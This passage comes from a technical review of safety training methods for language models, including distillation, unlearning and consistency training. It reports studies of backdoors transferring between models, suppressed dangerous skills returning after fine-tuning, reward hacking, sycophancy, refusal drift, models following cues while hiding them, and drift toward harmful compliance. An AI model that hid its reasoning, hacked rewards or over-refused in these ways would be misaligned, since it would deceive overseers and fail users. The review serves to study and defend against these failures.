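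The effect was weaker when Mistral models were the teachers, and the Granite student showed almost none. The students also didn't consistently become more or less willing to answer harmful requests. Later training to prefer safe responses raised harm avoidance but didn't close the gap with students of the unmodified teacher.

### Matched outputs with the skill still in place

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning is meant to remove a skill from a trained model, but often it only suppresses the skill, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. They asked whether this would still happen if unlearning could make the model's outputs perfect.

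The team trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. The oracle never learned Korean, so its outputs are the ideal result of unlearning it. The team then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token distributions on both English and Korean text, using forward KL. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The matching loss approached zero for both.

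Next, the team fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates for each and recording the fastest relearning. The student that started from the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in an arithmetic experiment with 300-million-parameter models, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

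A model with two weights shows how identical outputs can hide this difference. One part of the network detects a feature with strength $a$, and another passes it to the output with strength $b$, so the skill is the product $ab$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1/3$ at the start, the skill is 1. Gradient descent in small steps towards an output of zero keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. It ends at $b = 0$ and $a \approx 2.98$, so the output is always zero but the detector is almost intact.

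When the network is fine-tuned to bring the skill back, $ab$ at first grows at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 8.9. A new network with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$ also outputs zero on every input, so matching outputs can't distinguish the two networks. But its $a^2 + b^2$ is 0.01, so it starts learning the skill almost 900 times more slowly.

Since real developers have no oracle, Lee's team also tried three existing unlearning methods. The team used each method to suppress the skill in the original model, then distilled that model into a new one with random weights. In both language and arithmetic tests, the new model resisted relearning better than the suppressed one, and sometimes almost as well as the oracle. The improvement was smallest when unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, the model suppressed by the least effective method still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and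 division problems, compared with 1.3% for another.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the team developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to remove, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower and repair more expensive. In the two-weight model, $\alpha = 0.6$ without noise would cut the initial speed of relearning to 16% of its previous value. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

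The benefit was less clear on a larger pretrained model. The team used a mild version, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects it did too little distillation to repair the model, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

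### How the findings fit together

| Experiment | Student's starting weights | Inputs on which it matched the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues, backdoor | same base model as the teacher | number lists | part of a hidden behaviour transferred |
| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | different base model | unrelated instructions | nothing measurable transferred |
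| Behrens and Zdeborová | same type of model | other memorised sequences | many hidden facts transferred |
| Tang and Yen | different base model | science and reasoning questions | a disposition transferred |
| Lee and colleagues, oracle | the model that had the skill | text with and without the skill | the skill disappeared from the outputs but returned quickly |
| Lee and colleagues, oracle | random | text with and without the skill | the skill was slow to appear |

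Different starting weights explain most of the apparent conflict. In subliminal learning, the student starts from the weights the teacher had before it gained the trait, so matching moves the student in roughly the same direction as the teacher. In oracle matching, the student starts with a skill that the oracle never had. Training changes the student's outputs, but once they match the oracle's, it does not push the student to remove whatever produces the skill. The theorem does not contradict this, because the oracle's weights are not a small step away from the student's.

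Lee's team distilled a model that still had a suppressed skill into a student with random weights, and the student mostly failed to inherit the skill. The result also fits subliminal learning, since we would expect it if hidden traits transfer mainly between models with related weights.

The choice of inputs matters too. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment, soft labels on enough similar inputs revealed facts about the others, even without a signal from shared weights. In Lee's experiment, the student matched the oracle on Korean text but could still relearn Korean. Covering the inputs better can therefore give a student more information about what its teacher would do, without removing abilities the student already had.

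Finally, the experiments test behaviour differently. Dubiński's backdoor appeared when a prompt contained the trigger, while Lee's hidden skill appeared only after fine-tuning. A student can show no sign of a skill on any prompt and still need little fine-tuning to gain it.

### A student that starts as its teacher

In invariance training, the student is a copy of its teacher. The consequences below are inferences from these experiments, and no one has shown them for invariance training.

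The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, so it already has all of the teacher's traits, including any backdoor. Training would probably leave a backdoor in place unless the pairs happened to include its trigger, and a loss that limits drift would help preserve it.

The teacher's prompt is a more likely source of unwanted traits. Han's compression pairs use a prompted teacher to train an unprompted student with the same weights, as in the owl experiment. Akhondzadeh's team sometimes does the same, giving the teacher a refusal instruction. The student could therefore pick up broader effects of the added text, such as a general tendency to refuse, and show them on unrelated prompts. Akhondzadeh's models did refuse many more harmless requests, but training on so many refusals would explain the increase without any hidden signal.

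In ordinary invariance pairs, only the student's prompt contains the extra text. If that text affects the model roughly as a small change in weights would, training should push the weights in the opposite direction, which could also affect unrelated prompts. For example, a model trained to ignore users' opinions might become slightly more contrary in general. Han's results show little sign of this, since when the prompt didn't suggest a wrong answer, the models chose that answer about as often as before training.

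The unlearning results suggest that a short period of fine-tuning might restore the old weakness. The student starts from weights that follow planted instructions or agree with users, and training stops changing them once the outputs match. RAISED's very low drift on ordinary questions is good for usefulness, but it also suggests that the model remains close to the original.

The comparison with unlearning is imperfect, though, because Lee's team wanted to remove a skill altogether, while an agent must still be able to send an email when its user asks. Invariance training must teach the model when to follow an instruction without removing its ability to do so. Even a student restarted from random weights would still be able to obey an attacker, because it has to relearn how to follow instructions to be useful.

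Relearning also matters less when an attacker can only plant an instruction in a web page, because that doesn't change the model's weights. It matters more when the weights are published, because anyone can then fine-tune the model, and a developer could weaken the defence by accident while fine-tuning it for another purpose. The invariance training results reported earlier come from tests with prompts and prefilled openings, so they don't show how well the training holds up under fine-tuning.

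### An experiment for invariance training

A direct test would need an oracle, meaning a model without the weakness being tested. One is hard to find for a weakness like sycophancy because nearly every chat model is somewhat sycophantic. Researchers could instead create a weakness by taking a model that ignores a made-up marker in tool outputs and training a copy to obey any instruction that follows the marker. The original model would then be the oracle.

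The weakened copy would serve as the frozen teacher on clean prompts and as the starting point for two students. Both students would train on the same prompt pairs and stored teacher responses, for the same number of updates. They would differ only in their targets, as in the comparison proposed earlier for BCT. One would train on the teacher's full distributions and the other on the stored tokens. Running the comparison with one stored response per prompt, and again with many, would show how much of any difference comes from sampling noise. Another pair of students could start from weights that had been partly randomised and then repaired, as in UNDO.

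The researchers would compare versions of the students that agree equally well with the teacher on held-out attacks of the familiar kind. They would then run three further tests:

1. Try to bring out the weakness with reworded attacks, prefilled openings and an attacker trained against each student.
2. Fine-tune each student on a few examples of obeying the marker, using several learning rates, and compare the fastest relearning with that of the original model.
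3. Repeat the training with an irrelevant instruction in the teacher's prompt, such as a preference for owls, filter out visible traces, and check whether the students acquire it.

If the soft-target student resisted the first set of attacks better, soft targets would have transferred more than the behaviour on familiar attacks. If both students relearned the weakness much faster than the original model, the form of the target would have had little effect on what remained in the weights. If only the partly randomised students relearned it slowly, that would suggest the starting weights mattered instead. If the soft-target student acquired a stronger preference for owls, the information that makes soft targets useful would also have transferred an unwanted preference.

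An artificial weakness might be easier to remove than one a model acquired during its original training. A good result on this test would therefore need a follow-up on sycophancy or real injected instructions, where researchers could still compare how fast students relearn the weakness without an oracle.

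## How the training fails and how to test for it

The matching loss measures only the difference between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions, so it can fall to zero while the model gets worse in ways that only other tests would detect.

### Copying a flawed teacher

The student learns whatever the teacher does on the clean prompt, including its faults. If a model misbehaves on 60% of clean prompts and 40% of perturbed ones, perfect matching raises the rate on perturbed prompts to 60%.

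Africa and Mani tested consistency training on 108 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to misbehave. Some exploited flaws in how their work was graded (reward hacking), and some had become broadly harmful after training on risky financial advice (emergent misalignment). Others rated restaurant reviews by an irrelevant word, or confirmed users' wrong arithmetic. The paper reports 602 runs of seven training methods. Five fine-tune a model on its own responses after selecting or revising them in some way, and the other two are BCT and ACT, the activation-matching method. The table gives the average change in misbehaviour for BCT and ACT, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

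| | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Irrelevant word | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The rise in sycophancy was statistically significant for ACT but not for BCT, which lowered it in 7 of the 20 runs.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues had found that both methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Irpan's team trained ordinary chat models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. The organisms were sycophantic from the start, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. A separate comparison of Llama models fits this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in organisms built from base models, which have had no chat training, and lowered it by 0.2 points in those built from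 instruction-tuned models.

The paper's example of a sycophancy pair fits less well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the perturbed prompt adds a user's wrong answer. The clean prompt gives the model nothing to agree with, so training the model to copy its answer to that prompt shouldn't make it more agreeable.

General damage to the models may explain part of the results. After BCT the organisms averaged 25.7% on the MMLU exam, and after ACT 28.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The other five methods left them at about 52%. The exact figures are uncertain because the appendix's averages by model are inconsistent with these averages by method. A model that can no longer do a task may also be unable to cheat at it, which would exaggerate the fall in reward hacking. In the sycophancy test, the judge had to label each response as agreeing or correcting,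 with no option for a useless response.

It is also unclear whether these BCT runs used hard or soft targets. The main text describes fine-tuning on a sampled response, while the appendix gives a loss that matches the clean prompt's full distribution at temperature 1. In principle, training on soft targets should reproduce a fault at least as faithfully as training on samples, because a soft target includes the fault's exact probability, but Africa and Mani didn't compare the two.

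A developer can check for this problem before training by measuring how often the model shows the fault on clean prompts. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy first and testing for misbehaviour again after consistency training. The later tests should cover more than the original fault. On StrongREJECT, which measures harmful answers, the organisms' average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

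The same copying is useful when the model behaves well without the prompt. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, started from models that had learned harmful behaviour under a system prompt describing that behaviour. The models behaved well without the prompt, but restoring it brought the harmful behaviour back. They sampled about 200 responses without the prompt and trained each model to give the same responses with it. On a dataset of dangerous sports advice, three models' rates of misaligned responses under the prompt fell from between 28.9% and 40.4% to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead achieved only part of this reduction. Paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect.

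A commenter on the post worried that a model trained this way might learn to ignore system instructions regardless of their content. One result makes this plausible. When told to be a malicious, evil assistant, the original chat models gave misaligned answers 60.1% of the time, and the fully trained ones 11% to 17%. The trained models are safer here, but they are also less responsive to the instruction. Testing them on harmless system instructions would show whether they also follow those less often.

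### Ignoring content that matters

A consistency loss is lowest when the added text has no effect, whether that text is right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own. If a user's suggestions are right 80% of the time, a model that ignores them completely scores 20 points lower than one that always follows them. If the suggestions are right 20% of the time, it scores 40 points higher.

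*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* measures this side effect for BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, which the section on cue mention explains. The team trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions with a suggested answer. They then tested each model on questions it got wrong without help, suggesting either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training weakened the influence of both kinds by similar amounts. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

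About a fifth of the training suggestions were correct, but the models didn't learn to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. BCT trains a model to give its own clean answer, and Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions where the suggestion was correct. On those 144 questions, the training taught Gemma to reject the right answer.

The team tried to repair the targets in two ways. The first used the answer key to keep correct targets, replace wrong ones when the user was right, and drop the remaining questions. The second shifted the model's clean distribution towards the suggested letter, as if the user were right with a fixed probability, and sampled the target from the result. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones.

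A model can learn to follow good suggestions and ignore bad ones only if it can tell them apart and the training rewards it for doing so. The paper cites work by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the suggestion was right. Their models still benefited from correct suggestions. This method requires labels, which invariance training was meant to avoid. For agents, Dhouib and colleagues addressed the problem through their choice of tasks, many of which a student can't finish without following legitimate guidance from a tool.

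### Fixes that don't carry over

The same experiments show that a fix can fall short on prompts unlike its training examples. In training, every suggestion came before the question. When the team tested suggestions at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue following in either model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before training.

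The team also compared cases that the original model followed about equally often, because suggestions near the end might be stronger. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful cue following when the cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Varying the suggestion's position during training made BCT work on suggestions at the end of the prompt in both models, but on Llama it halved the effect on suggestions at the start.

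Transfer was weaker for five other kinds of cue that never appeared in training, such as a planted earlier answer or a set of wrongly answered examples. Rate matching transferred best, but on Gemma this was partly an artefact, because the trained model answered D to 54% of clean questions. A model that always answers D never follows a suggestion of A, B or C, so it looks robust unless one also checks its answers to clean prompts.

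The researchers also examined a small set of attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer in the original models. After training, they reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The trained models were still using these heads, though training had reduced the heads' effect on the answer.

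A weakness that remains in the weights could return with further training. To test this, the team fine-tuned each student for 125 steps on ordinary instructions. The Gemma students lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original Gemma more likely to follow suggestions, and once the team subtracted that increase, no method's loss was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The results for Llama were less clear. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental damage, but the team didn't try to restore the weakness deliberately.

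### Following a cue without mentioning it

The teacher's prompt doesn't include the user's remark, so the teacher normally won't mention it. Matching every token therefore trains the student not to mention the remark either, even when doing so would be harmless or useful.

Suppose the teacher in the metals example would mention a user's suggestion once in 100,000 responses. One student mentions the suggestion in 30% of responses but gives each answer as often as the teacher does. Another never mentions it but chooses platinum 25% of the time instead of the teacher's 7%, and gives its other answers proportionally less often.

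| | Mentions the suggestion | Chooses platinum | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | almost never | 7% | | |
| Open student | 30% | 7% | 0.36 | 2.84 |
| Silent student | never | 25% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Both divergences favour the silent student, although it is the only one that the suggestion still influences.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* calls this problem obfuscation and proposes matching how often an outcome occurs. The method samples $N$ responses to each version of a question and records whether each response gives the suggested answer ($T_i = 1$) or not ($T_i = 0$). If $p$ is the share that does so on the perturbed prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share on the clean one, each response to the perturbed prompt gets the reward

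$$r_i = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p).$$

With shares of 40% and 5%, a response that gives the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. A response that discusses the suggestion and rejects it gets the same reward as one that ignores it. The rewards shrink to zero as the two shares converge.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that kind and five others. BCT reduced cue following more than rate matching did on the trained kind. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching significantly reduced cue following with gpt-oss-20b, mainly because BCT backfired when an earlier conversation turn contained a planted answer.

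The team then counted how often responses mentioned the cue, using only questions where adding it had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT substantially reduced mentions of both the trained cue and the others in both models. A control trained on the same kind of targets without cues mentioned them about as often as the original model. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the five untrained cues, but it did significantly reduce mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss-20b.

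Rate matching needs fewer questions but more computation. It worked with 64 questions, each requiring 128 responses to each version, or 16,384 responses in all. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. The reward also constrains only the chosen outcome, which allowed Gemma to drift towards answering D. The paper describes an extra reward that holds the clean share near its starting value, but the team didn't use it.

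An outcome reward doesn't guarantee open reasoning either. If responses that mention the cue also tend to follow it, penalizing the outcome will also discourage mentioning the cue. The paper suggests that developers could add a reward for mentioning a cue. None of these studies measured how often responses mention the cue after training on full soft targets, but the calculation above gives good reason to expect the same pressure against mentioning it.

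### Drift when the teacher changes

A frozen teacher limits how far matching can shift a student's behavior. If each updated student becomes the next teacher, small shifts can accumulate. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and some extra text in the teacher's prompt adds 0.5 to the log-odds of compliance. A student that learns to match this frozen teacher will comply 1.6% of the time. If the student then becomes the teacher and the process repeats with the same shift each time, compliance reaches 60% after ten rounds.

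*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* reports drift of this size from harmless-looking text. The researchers trained models on 20 harmful requests that the models initially handled safely. The teacher's prompt also contained a short remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher's token distributions without seeing the remark. Each update also changed the teacher.

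Training with the remark "Excellent" and teacher-written responses raised compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 (both 14 billion parameters). Student-written responses gave smaller increases, to between 47% and 57%. The remark "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise. These figures come from close to the worst point in training, because the team picked the stage with the highest harmful-compliance scores on held-out questions, after excluding models that produced too much nonsense.

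The mechanism must be more complicated than the calculation above, since "Excellent" didn't make the original models more compliant. The researchers suspect that it slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and that repetition amplifies the change. Those tokens often determine whether a model refuses, and the divergence from the original model was largest on them. Compliance increased more in larger models, by up to 64 points at 32 billion parameters.

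The problem also occurred without harmful training requests. Random harmless prompts didn't cause it, but the team found some that did by searching for prompts whose updates favoured unsafe answers. The search relied on a model that was already misaligned, so the result shows that such prompts exist, but not that a developer would come across them by chance.

These experiments are closer to compression pairs, where the teacher has the extra text, than to ordinary invariance pairs. They are most relevant to methods that replace the teacher between rounds and give it added instructions, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues do. A team that must replace the teacher should measure drift from the original model, not just from the previous round.

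A teacher's extra information can change a student's style as well as its knowledge. Baumann and colleagues gave a teacher the worked solution to a mathematics problem, which made the teacher's responses concise and confident. The student copied this style, and its responses got shorter. Its scores improved on the training problems but stayed flat on other mathematics tests. A change in response length is therefore a warning sign that is easy to check.

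Their remedy uses a second teacher that has seen a wrong solution. The training signal for a token $y$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_{\text{right}}(y)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(y)},$$

where the two probabilities come from the teachers with the right and wrong solutions. Suppose the student writes "Wait" with probability 0.10, and both teachers give it 0.02. Matching the first teacher would discourage the word, with a signal of −1.61. The contrast gives zero, because the solution's correctness made no difference to the word. With this signal, scores rose on both the training problems and the other tests, and response length stayed under control. An equivalent for safety guidelines would need a misleading guideline to set against each good one, and Baumann's team didn't test that.

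The model can also drift towards refusal, as it did in several of the jailbreak experiments. This shows up as a falling answer rate on safe requests that contain alarming words, which is another reason to include such requests in the training set.

### Why agreement has a ceiling

A simple test of invariance is to sample one answer to the clean prompt and one to the perturbed prompt, and check whether they agree. Even a perfect model will often fail this test. If it gives three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on both prompts, the samples agree with probability

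$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54.$$

The other 46% of comparisons show a change that the added text didn't cause.

A higher agreement score can even indicate a worse match, because agreement can rise when the student becomes more certain, not only when it becomes more invariant. For example, a student that always gives the first answer to the perturbed prompt agrees with samples from the clean prompt 70% of the time, although its distribution has changed.

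Two samples from each prompt solve this problem. Let $p$ and $q$ be the answer distributions on the clean and perturbed prompts. Samples from the same prompt agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$ or $\sum_i q_i^2$, and samples from different prompts with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. These combine into

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i q_i = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The student that always gives the first answer scores 0.54 + 1 − 1.40 = 0.14. Taking the most probable answer each time removes the sampling noise but creates another problem. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 can reverse the answer, while a shift from 0.95 to 0.60 may leave it unchanged.

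Chance changes also make it harder to measure how often a model mentions the cue. Suppose a user suggests an answer that the model already gives with probability 0.2. An invariant model will switch to that answer by chance in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of comparisons, even though the suggestion had no influence. Suppose real influence causes switches in another 30% of comparisons, and the model mentions the cue in all of these but in none of the chance switches. It then mentions the cue in 30/46 = 65% of switches. If training cuts the real switches to 5% of comparisons, this rate falls to 5/21 = 24%, although the model still mentions the cue every time it causes a switch.

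This probably doesn't explain all of BCT's effect on mentions. Chance switches are equally common in both directions, but the rate-matching team found far fewer switches away from the suggested answer than towards it. Rate matching also reduced cue following on Llama's untrained cues as much as BCT did, without a significant fall in mentions.

### What to test

The tests below cover different failures, so passing one can't make up for skipping another.

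| Test | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of perturbation | New cue types, wordings and positions, as well as new questions | Improvement only on the trained kind |
| Adaptive attacks | Success of an attacker trained against this student, including with prefilled openings | Success far above the rate for fixed attacks |
| Drift on ordinary prompts | Divergence from the original model at each position, response length, and refusals of harmless requests | Large changes in the first tokens, or more refusals |
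| Legitimate cues | Correct suggestions on the same questions as wrong ones, and tasks that depend on a tool's guidance | Correct suggestions lose as much influence as wrong ones |
| Cue mention | How often responses mention a cue that changed the answer, allowing for chance changes | Fewer mentions while the cue still has influence |
| Capabilities | Mathematics, science, coding and instruction following with full written answers | Lower scores, or answers in the wrong format |

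The drift test should include requests that the original model refuses. RAISED's low average drift was measured on questions chosen to avoid refusals, so it can't show whether training changed when the model refuses.

Every test needs to compare the trained student with the original model and with a control student trained on the same responses without the perturbation, like the one Chua and colleagues used. In the study of cue selectivity, this kind of control training gave Gemma two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue but made Llama follow cues more often.

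That study also found two problems with scoring. The answer read from the first token's probabilities differed from the model's written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. Merging the small trained matrices into the model's weights at 16-bit precision changed the results of 48 of 51 saved models by more than the team's preset tolerance. Final tests should therefore use written answers and the exact weights the developer plans to release.
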